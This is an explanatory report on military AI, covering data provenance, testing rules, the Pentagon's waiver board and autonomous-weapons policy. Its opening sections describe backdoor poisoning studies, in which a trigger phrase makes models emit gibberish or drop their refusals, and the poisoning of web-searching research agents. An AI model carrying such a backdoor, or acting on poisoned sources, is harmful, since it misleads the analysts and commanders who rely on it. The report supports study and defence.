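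The best measurements come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by gibberish.

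The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250. Models of every size then produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

The poison made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text, or about one word fragment in 620,000. A spot check would almost certainly miss it. Provenance records give a developer a better chance, because the developer can use them to leave out websites that anyone can edit, or to find everything that came from a source that later looks suspicious.

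The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. This may be the more relevant result for militaries, which often adapt commercial models. Souly and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate.

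The experiments have limits. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a military attacker would want something subtler, such as a model that overlooks one type of missile launcher. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small by 2026 standards. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, though at uneven rates.

### Contaminated sources

An attacker may be able to corrupt an AI assessment without touching the training data, because many AI tools search for documents when a user asks a question and write their answer from the results. If the tool searches a fixed collection, the agency knows the sources in advance and can limit who adds to them, though the collection may lack the latest news. A tool that searches the open web has no such protection, and *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) warns that material posted by ordinary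 users can mislead it.

AI also makes it easy to create the appearance of agreement. For each of a set of questions, *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) collected ten web pages and had a small model mix their contents into 20 new articles. Anyone counting pages would find 30 sources, although all the information came from the original ten. The study also built a second set of deliberately misleading articles.

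Directive 206's preference for the most original source is a good defence against this, if the analyst can find that source. If the data came from an anonymous web page, the analyst may not be able to trace it any further. The origin should then be recorded as unknown, which should lower the analyst's confidence.

An agency can also contaminate its own files. Suppose the office saves its November summary about Building 14 in the same database as the original entry. In December another model finds both and reports that two sources identify the building as a barracks, even though both trace back to the same 2023 photograph.

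Researchers have begun to study such loops. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated a model that answers questions from web documents and then finds its own earlier answers among the sources, and reported that the responses "collapse". *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) studied a related problem in medicine by training models on clinical text that earlier models had written, repeating the process over four generations. The text became less varied and lost rare medical findings, and doctors had to revise the resulting discharge summaries more heavily.

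Losing rare details would be just as harmful in intelligence as in hospitals. Four complaints about fuel among several hundred intercepts, for example, can change the meaning of the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the settings differ, and because retraining a model is different from saving a summary in a database.

To address this problem, Air Combat Command requires its annual assessments to "ensure separation of AI outputs from data collections", which in this case would keep the November summary out of the evidence files. A yearly check would be slow to catch AI outputs in a database that changes every day. An automatic tag on each output would work faster, provided it stays attached when someone copies the text.

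### Well-documented falsehoods

A provenance record shows where a claim came from, but not whether it is true. Suppose an enemy headquarters knows that someone is listening and broadcasts a false order to withdraw. The record may correctly give the frequency, the time, the translator and the model that summarised the order, and the order would still be false. The record helps the analyst ask who sent the message and who else has reported a withdrawal, but the analyst needs other evidence to answer those questions.

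Poorly documented information can also be correct. An anonymous caller who correctly reports that children now attend classes in Building 14 leaves almost no record. An agency that automatically discarded such information would lose its best warning. It should instead treat the call as a reason to take a new photograph.

### Secret sources and secret training data

Classification often keeps the record from the people who most need it. Directive 206 lets analysts leave details out of an endnote if including them would make it more highly classified than the report. ODNI sets a stricter default for AI models that could reveal classified data they have been given. Their outputs take the highest classification of all that data, unless existing guidance justifies a different marking. A summary of newspaper articles could therefore be top secret by default because the model had been given a top-secret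 file.

These rules protect sources, but they also reduce the number of people who can catch a mistake. An officer planning a strike might receive Building 14's coordinates without the photograph or its date. Agencies could often share the month and year of collection without naming the sensor, and for Building 14 that would be enough to show the problem.

Commercial secrecy can hide another part of the chain, the data used to train the model. The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, lists the unclear provenance of AI models as a supply-chain risk. Because new language models cost so much to train, many organisations build on another developer's model, and that developer may treat its training data as a trade secret. The U.S. Code requires ODNI to set minimum documentation for AI that agencies buy, but it does not specify that suppliers must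 provide a full list of training sources. Air Combat Command's contracts must stop suppliers from training foundation models on government data without approval, but this does not help an agency trace the supplier's own data. If the agency cannot see the supplier's records, it has to judge the model by testing how it behaves.

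## How are military AI systems tested before and after they are fielded?

The Pentagon has detailed guidance on testing AI before and after it enters service. Most of it is policy or advice, and since January 2026 a Pentagon board has been able to waive requirements that do not come from a statute. The strategy that created the board also aims to put new commercial models into service within 30 days of their public release. The office that independently assesses weapons tests has lost about half its civilian posts.

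### The four parts of TEVV

TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Suppose an army buys software that looks for missile launchers in satellite images. In the test, engineers run the software on a set of images and record what it flags. In the evaluation, they judge whether those results are good enough for the job. To verify the software, they check that it meets its written specification, which might require it to find 95 percent of launchers in clear daylight. To validate it, they check that it works for its intended use.

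Software can pass verification, which checks it against its specification, and still fail validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs. For example, a missile-launcher detector could meet a specification that omits camouflage nets but miss launchers the enemy has covered with them. Militaries try to catch such problems through operational testing, in which ordinary troops use a system in conditions close to combat.

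### Why a "95 percent" detector is usually wrong

Suppose the images show 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real launchers. The detector finds 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 percent of everything else.

| | Launchers | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about one in six, are correct. Most are false because launchers are rare and the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of a very large number of harmless objects. An analyst who spent one minute on each alarm would need almost ten hours to check them all.

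The same detector would look excellent on a test set in which half of the 10,000 images showed launchers. It would raise 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, and the supplier could truthfully report that 95 percent of its alarms were right. Testers therefore need to know how common the target is where troops will use the software. In the original example, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 percent of the harmless objects for even half of its alarms to be right.

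### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system has completed a number of tests without an error, and the buyer wants to know whether its true error rate is below 1 percent. If the rate were exactly 1 percent, the system would have a 0.99 chance of passing any one test, and a chance of 0.99ⁿ of passing *n* independent tests in a row. For 95 percent confidence, the buyer needs enough tests to push that chance below 5 percent:

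0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so *n* > ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 percent, a buyer needs 299 tests without an error. Dividing three by the number of flawless tests gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 flawless tests. If one test fails, the buyer would need 473 tests in total to support the 1 percent claim.

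The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and represent real use. Three hundred frames from one video of one truck are little more than one test, and 300 pictures taken in sunshine do not test how the system performs in fog. A buyer who wanted the same assurance in each of four settings, such as desert, forest, snow and city, would need about 300 tests per setting, or 1,200 in total.

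An error rate of 1 percent may also be too high. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. On a list of that length, a 1 percent error rate would mean about ten wrong targets.

### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

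The launcher detector is a fixed classifier. It does one job, gives one of a few possible answers, and stays the same until someone replaces it. Testers can collect images, label each one with the correct answer, and count the detector's mistakes.

A language model can both translate intercepts and draft assessments, but a good result on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do the other. It may answer the same question differently when asked twice. Its answers can be partly right, so someone has to read and grade them, and two graders may disagree. The supplier also keeps changing the model. Each new version is strictly a new system, so the count of 300 flawless tests starts again. Changing the model's instructions or the documents it can search may also alter its behaviour.

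Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, write that an AI system's performance can depend on the chips that run it. A model that worked well in a data centre may therefore need another test on the small computer a unit carries in the field. They consider exhaustive testing of such systems infeasible and recommend checking how performance holds up across a range of conditions.

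Published scores also go out of date quickly. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94 percent of the time. Those scores do not indicate the error rates of models in late 2026. Even in 2025, the range was so wide that a buyer could not have used one model's score to predict another's. The benchmark's questions also differ from military work, such as summarising 300 intercepts. An agency choosing a model now has to test it on the agency's own tasks.

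### The Pentagon's test guidance

In 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled systems. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, explains that government test data must be independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could score well because it was trained on the same examples. The manual also introduces "data cards", which describe the contents of a dataset. But the armed services label their data differently, so one service's testers may have to convert another's data before using it.

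Pentagon testers also use an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for particular conditions. For the launcher detector, testers might claim that it finds nine in ten launchers in daylight over desert, present the test results, and state that nobody has tried it in snow, so that a commander could see when to distrust it.

Each service decides how much evidence an assurance case needs. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would not even have to read the Air Force's results. Some new testing would be sensible, because the model would be used on ships instead of aircraft. But Courtney objects that the services do not share rules on sample sizes, statistical methods or acceptable risk, which makes even good evidence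 hard to reuse.

A system usually also needs an "authorization to operate", an official's decision that it is secure enough to run on a particular network. According to Courtney, getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services the paper covers. In the Army, approval for an office network does not automatically extend to devices in the field.

For an intelligence model, this kind of approval is only part of accreditation, the formal acceptance of a system for a stated use, because a secure model can still write bad summaries. Intelligence agencies have separate duties to evaluate, register and audit their models, but an accreditation is most useful when it specifies both a version and a task. A model approved to translate radio traffic, for instance, should need separate approval to judge whether a brigade is about to attack. Testers could check that second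 task by giving the model hundreds of old reports, including a few that contradict the obvious conclusion, and seeing whether its summary mentions those few. Such a test might have revealed the missing fuel complaints in the earlier example.

### Do the buying rules reach the people who buy AI?

In a June 2026 study, Lugo and Davis of Purdue University examined whether the Pentagon's rules tell a purchasing team what to do under the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They imagined a program called Targeting AI that would combine images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. They worked through the program's planning stage on paper, noting which documents the team would have to write and which rules applied.

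For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights, which helped them separate problems specific to AI from general vagueness in the rules. They scored the guidance on five concerns as "explicit", "partial" or "absent". "Partial" meant that relevant guidance existed but was not specific enough for teams to apply consistently.

| Concern | Score for Targeting AI | Main finding |
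|---|---|---|
| Data governance and rights | Partial | Rules cover protection and ownership, but set no minimum for provenance or labelling quality |
| Testing (TEVV) | Explicit | A required test strategy, combined with separate AI guidance, covers variable behaviour and operating conditions |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | Security rules are strong, but no required record links each release to its data, model and settings |
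| Management after fielding | Partial | Rules support monitoring, but set no clear trigger for retraining or fresh approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Principles cover accountability and human control, but no required document or review puts them into effect |

The score for human oversight matters most for a targeting system. The Pentagon's ethical principles and its 2022 strategy on responsible AI both call for accountability and human control, but the pathway has no fixed step for checking that an operator will be able to override the system in practice. A program could move from planning into development without a written plan for oversight. The flight planner did not have this problem because a person can check a route against known figures for fuel, weight and weather. Users of Targeting AI would have to supervise uncertain recommendations and recognise when the system was outside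 the conditions it could handle.

Lugo and Davis propose a special route for AI within the existing pathway, with required content on data, retraining and human oversight. Their evidence is limited because only one of them, who had experience in defence purchasing, assigned the scores, and they didn't test whether a second expert would agree. The programs were also imaginary, and the study covered only planning documents, so it can't show whether a careful team would do much more than the rules require.

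The good score for testing is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on supplementary guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The core rules contain little about AI, so a team that missed the supplement could test a language model like ordinary software. The researchers also compiled their list of documents in November 2025, two months before a new strategy required the same office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy's demand for speed.

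### Testing after fielding

An AI system can perform worse over time even if nobody changes it. For example, snow or newly repainted enemy launchers can make images differ from those in the training set. Engineers call this drift. Lugo and Davis found that a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gives purchasing teams useful tools against drift, including contract terms for continued testing and standards that new versions must meet before release. The memorandum does not specify how far performance must fall before a team has to act. Lugo and Davis also warn that teams may treat a major model change as a routine software update and skip the checks it needs.

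Monitoring requires correct answers to compare with the machine's, and these are scarce in war. Analysts could check a random sample of the launcher detector's results every week. The sample must include objects the detector did not flag, because the five launchers it missed are among them. But only about one in 1,900 unflagged objects is a launcher, so a small sample would probably miss all five. Testers could instead park a few of their own launchers where the satellite will photograph them and count how many the detector finds.

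An agency can test every new version of a language model on a private set of questions with known answers. The questions have to stay private because a supplier could otherwise train the model on them, deliberately or by accident.

### The 30-day target and the waiver board

The Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that calls for an "AI-first" force. It directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the latest models can enter service within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The office must also measure how quickly major projects deploy AI and report the results monthly.

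The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the Pentagon must eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that Congress has not written into law. These include many testing safeguards, which are set out in manuals and departmental instructions.

The strategy doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, limit how long they last or explain what will replace a missing test, though the board could use this power sparingly. Waivers under the rescinded 2024 framework had a time limit, and the number granted was public.

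### Speed and trust

The Department of War describes military AI as a race and argues that forces cannot rely on models that are months or years old. It says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that a model may not behave as its users intend. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers to testing and data sharing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

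This argument has some merit. If approval takes six months and suppliers release better models every three, troops will always be using an older model, which may make more mistakes. The strategy also calls for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days. This feedback can expose problems that laboratory tests miss, though operators can report only the errors they notice.

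Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal. But they argue that rushed testing defeats its own purpose, because users will learn to distrust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out how it fails. They also worry about automation bias, since users tend to trust fluent answers with precise coordinates. Operators could do both in turn, relying on a new model until it makes a serious mistake and then abandoning it.

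The prediction that troops will bypass poorly tested AI is plausible, but the rapid growth in access to Maven gives it little support so far. However, access is an imperfect measure of trust, since some people may use Maven because their commanders expect them to.

Testing capacity may be a bigger constraint than the rules. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. They also say it missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Since the board could already waive many testing rules, those rules were probably not the only cause of delay.

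A 30-day target can still leave time for good testing. A computer can put 300 questions to a language model in minutes. Most of the work is collecting realistic questions, agreeing on the right answers and grading the results, and an agency can do much of this before the new model arrives. Thirty days might then be enough for a translation tool, but is much less likely to be enough for a model that helps choose targets, because testers also need to watch operators use it under pressure.

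### Cuts to the operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's independent check on weapons testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The armed services run most tests themselves. The office reviews their plans and results and reports to the defense secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year and that redundant functions were slowing the delivery of weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The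 cyber assessment program regained most of its posts, going from ten to five and back to nine, but the land warfare team went from 19 to four and then only to five.

The number of weapon programs the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so staff cuts may not explain the whole drop. The office gives especially little attention to programs on the Pentagon's fast track. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight, watchdog finds* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that it was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 such programs in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work.

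In an August letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren's office (2026) said the testing office's budget had been cut by almost 80 percent. According to the letter, which draws on the GAO audit, officers had to take on more programs, or programs outside their expertise. When the testing office lost its contractors, staff also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. The lawmakers who signed the letter oppose the cuts, but these details come from GAO, which concluded that the cuts raise the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

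Congress has pushed back against cuts to the testing office. A news story republished by ArcaMax describes a fiscal 2026 spending agreement that includes $336 million for Pentagon test activities, about $18 million more than the White House requested. That sum covers more than this one office, so it does not show that the office recovered its budget. Separately, the 2026 defense authorization act requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

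The public can also see less of the office's work. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, writes that the office removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Warren's office says the annual reports were gone by 31 July.

Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. They may be right, since the services still test their own weapons. But independent opinions are particularly useful for AI, because a supplier's choice of test set can make a detector that is usually wrong look 95 percent reliable. Documentation also matters because a commander who knows that a detector fails in snow can stop relying on it in winter.

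### The missing standard methods

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, could fill some of these gaps. It ordered the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to produce standard TEVV methods for national security AI within 120 days, by 3 October. The methods must cover both the initial approval and the upkeep of high-security systems. If the services adopted them, a Navy tester would have more reason to accept Air Force evidence.

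It is unclear whether the methods exist. No published version was known as of early December 2026, but the deadline was for sending them to two White House officials for review, not for publishing them. The memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate" and allows classified versions, so the methods could be complete but secret.

Courtney notes that Congress, in the 2026 defence authorization act, gave the Pentagon until June 2026 to set up an AI assessment team. The team must develop a department-wide framework with performance standards and testing procedures. The waiver board cannot cancel that requirement, but it could probably waive the resulting procedures unless Congress made them binding too.

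Even good testing methods would need staff and facilities. Nguyen and Horowitz call for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range, with the staff and computing power for both. Kane and Chaudhry complain that NSPM-11 doesn't name an office responsible for assurance or direct money to assurance. The memorandum does call for plans for an AI test range, but only if Congress provides the funds.

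## What must happen before an AI-enabled weapon is built and used?

Under the Pentagon's published 2023 policy, a weapon that can choose its own targets usually needs approval from three senior officials before full development starts, and again before troops receive it. A weapon whose operator chooses the targets needs testing and a legal review, but no senior approval. Software that only proposes targets, such as Maven, falls largely outside the policy. The White House ordered the Pentagon to update the policy by 3 September 2026. No published replacement was known by early December, so the 2023 policy is still the best public guide.

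Suppose the US Army wants a small attack drone that carries the missile-launcher detector from the earlier example. The steps required before the drone can enter service depend mostly on how much say its designers give a person in choosing the target.

### AI as a tool for building weapons

Programmers may well use AI to write some of the drone's code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September, encourages this. It also classes AI-written code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety. In the drone, that should include the code for arming the warhead and for calling off an attack.

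All AI-written code must go through the same or similar reviews and security tests as human-written code, and reviewers must look for logical errors and subtle bugs. Developers can't put non-public code into AI tools that the department hasn't approved. In *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, Harper (2026) reads the instruction as a hint that staff could be in trouble if something goes wrong.

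Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software. If someone later discovers a backdoor in one of those models, the Army can identify which weapons contain code that the model generated. Code.mil's *Play*, Pentagon guidance on AI agents, warns that it is harder to vouch for a program's components when an agent has written or heavily changed the code.

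The instruction does not cover software that the Pentagon funds as research or prototypes until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. A laboratory could therefore build the first version of the drone with AI-written code and keep no record of the model. The rules would apply once the Army decided to buy the drone, but by then the record might be hard to reconstruct. The instruction's section on AI also sets no limit on how much code one reviewer can approve in a day, although AI writes code faster than anyone can read it closely.

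AI can also help design the physical weapon. In NSPM-11, the White House directs the energy secretary to develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission, a government programme that uses AI to speed up science. The Energy Department oversees the laboratories that design US nuclear warheads, so the memorandum could easily extend to weapons design. But it names no design tasks and sets no checks on them, and the Pentagon's software instruction does not bind the Energy Department.

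The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy has a related project called Open Arsenal. *How the 2026 DoD AI Policy Shifts Defense AI*, a summary by the hardware supplier Sealevel, describes the project's aim as turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours, not years". Hours might be enough to retrain the drone to recognise a newly discovered launcher, but are unlikely to be enough to then test it in fog, snow and a city.

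### The legal review

A weapons review is a state's examination of whether it can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews. The United States never ratified that treaty, but the Pentagon's own directives require legal reviews.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires lawyers to check each planned purchase or modification of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon against domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

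Reviewers traditionally ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at military targets. For a drone with an ordinary warhead, the first two questions are fairly easy to answer. The third depends on test results, such as how often its detector mistakes a lorry for a launcher and in what surroundings. A lawyer who saw only the supplier's favourable test results could approve a drone that is usually wrong in the field.

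A weapons review also covers only the weapon and its expected uses. A commander could still break the law by sending a lawful drone over a crowded market. Software updates complicate review further, because a new version of the detector may recognise different objects as launchers. The directive requires legal review of modifications but does not specify how large a software change must be to require another review.

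### Who chooses the target?

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service, and last updated it in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target.

Under the directive, a weapon that selects and engages its own targets is autonomous. If an operator can stop an attack, the weapon is still autonomous, but the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The table applies these definitions to several versions of the drone and two other systems.

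| System | Category | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks a launcher on the screen and the drone homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The operator picks one column of launchers and the drone decides which to hit | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone searches a valley and attacks any launcher it finds, while an operator watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
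| The drone does the same with no link to an operator | Autonomous | Yes |
| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles by itself, and the crew can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous, for defence | No |
| A program marks possible launchers on a map for staff to consider | Usually not a weapon system | No |

The second and third rows are similar. The directive defines a specific target group as a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes general classes, such as every tank of one model. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, shows how the distinction could fail. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for single tanks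 nearby, they may attack vehicles that were never in the formation and that no operator has chosen. The article asks the Pentagon to settle such cases in the definition.

Some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because their users don't let them act autonomously. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drone can carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. The directive addresses this partly by considering intent. A weapon avoids senior review only if its makers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode, and commanders may not use or modify it in other ways without specific approval.

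That rule is sensible, but it depends on units obeying it under pressure. If jamming cut the link to the drone just as a launcher was preparing to fire, a unit whose drone had a hidden search-and-attack mode would have a strong reason to use it, and outsiders might never find out. Analysts still disagree about whether Turkish Kargu-2 drones acted autonomously in Libya's civil war, and the manufacturer denies that they did.

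The directive does not cover every AI-enabled weapon. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

### Two rounds of approval

If the Army wants the version that searches a valley by itself, it must ask for approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them the second. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports them. These are the main things the officials have to verify.

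| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the likelihood and consequences of failures | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in data, use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
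| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | The weapon's deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

At the first stage, officials must also verify that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The drone must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator. Before fielding, officials check that trained operators can understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing and switch its functions on and off.

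The first approval rests mostly on plans and the second mostly on evidence. Neither requires a particular error rate. The directive calls for "minimizing" failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing. Most of the launcher detector's alarms are false, so three sensible officials would presumably refuse to let it fire by itself, but they would be relying on their own judgment, not on a limit in the directive.

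Much early work needs neither approval. Formal development begins after engineers have matured the technology and reviewed a preliminary design. Fielding means operational use, so tests, exercises and experiments do not count. The Army could build several prototypes of the drone and fly them on a range before getting either approval, although the directive's general rules on design and testing would apply throughout.

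Both reviews start again if the Army changes the drone's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets so much that they "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, or if it expects very different enemy countermeasures. Moving the drone from desert to city should trigger new reviews, but a series of small software updates might never do so, even if their combined effect were large.

### Exemptions and waivers

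The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are the largest category. The second is supervised defences that protect crewed vehicles, or bases with people on them, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and the third is similar defences for deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. These defences are exempt only if they target equipment, so a gun that selected people as targets would need review. The fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, for example by disabling its electronics.

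The defensive exemptions make sense for a warship whose crew has only seconds to stop a missile. The exemption for uncrewed vessels is harder to justify on those grounds, because they have no crew to protect and the directive doesn't limit the exemption to sudden attacks.

Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review and the normal approvals for buying weapons. Program staff should record why they think a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. They can ask the working group for advice, but the directive does not require an outsider to check every exemption.

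In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver clause has no time limit. The waiver covers the two approvals and their checklist, but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

Outsiders can't tell how often any of this happens. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming." Just Security knows of no report that US forces have deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also of no official statement that they haven't. The Congressional Research Service's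 *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) in such weapons.

Officials have acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects at the Pentagon do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), which describes an October report by GAO. The projects GAO surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. Senior reviewers have to verify that a weapon complies with the Pentagon's AI principles, which is harder if the project has treated the guidelines as optional. However, these findings do not show that anyone skipped a senior review.

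### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". The requirement applies to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review.

The standard calls for human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" forces will use a weapon, according to Kelley Sayler, a congressional researcher quoted in *The NDAA*, a legal analysis of US defence acts (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). It does not require a person to approve every shot or control the weapon by hand. A person might study the area and decide to launch, and the weapon could then act alone.

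Before launching the searching drone, a commander might check recent images of the valley, confirm that no civilians live there, and limit the mission to one hour. That commander has made a judgment about force without seeing any of the launchers the drone will hit. A commander who sent the drone over a town for a week, without knowing what else was there, would also have made a judgment, but few people would call it appropriate. Most real missions would fall between these two, and the directive gives no test for deciding which are appropriate.

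American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation. Just Security lists the relevant factors as the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and the ways the weapon might fail. A flexible standard makes sense for a directive that covers both anti-missile guns and attack drones. But it is hard to enforce, because an investigator can't easily show that a commander used too little judgment if nobody has described how much is enough.

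The surrounding rules give the phrase some meaning. Operators need understandable controls and training in the weapon's limits, and those who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. An inspector could check most of these requirements. But the directive sets no minimum time for thinking and no minimum amount of information that a commander must have before launch.

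### Software that only proposes targets

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program such as Maven is usually a tool for staff. Even if the Army built the same software into a weapon, the weapon could still be semi-autonomous. The directive expressly allows semi-autonomous weapons to find, identify and prioritise targets, and to suggest them to operators, as long as an operator selects the targets. The directive's duties on testing, controls and legal review would then apply, but the senior review would not.

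This directive requires six approvals for a drone that might destroy three launchers in a valley, but none for Maven, which helped to draw up the first day's targets in the Iran campaign. The argument for the difference is that, with Maven, a person decides on each target. The strength of that argument depends on whether the person has the time and information to reject a bad one.

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, make this distinction even harder to draw. The supplier Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and Just Security says it is unclear where these fit in the Pentagon's categories. If an officer approved an agent's 50-step plan, and one step sent a drone to a particular building, it would be debatable whether the officer had selected that target. Just Security calls for the new directive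 to cover such uses.

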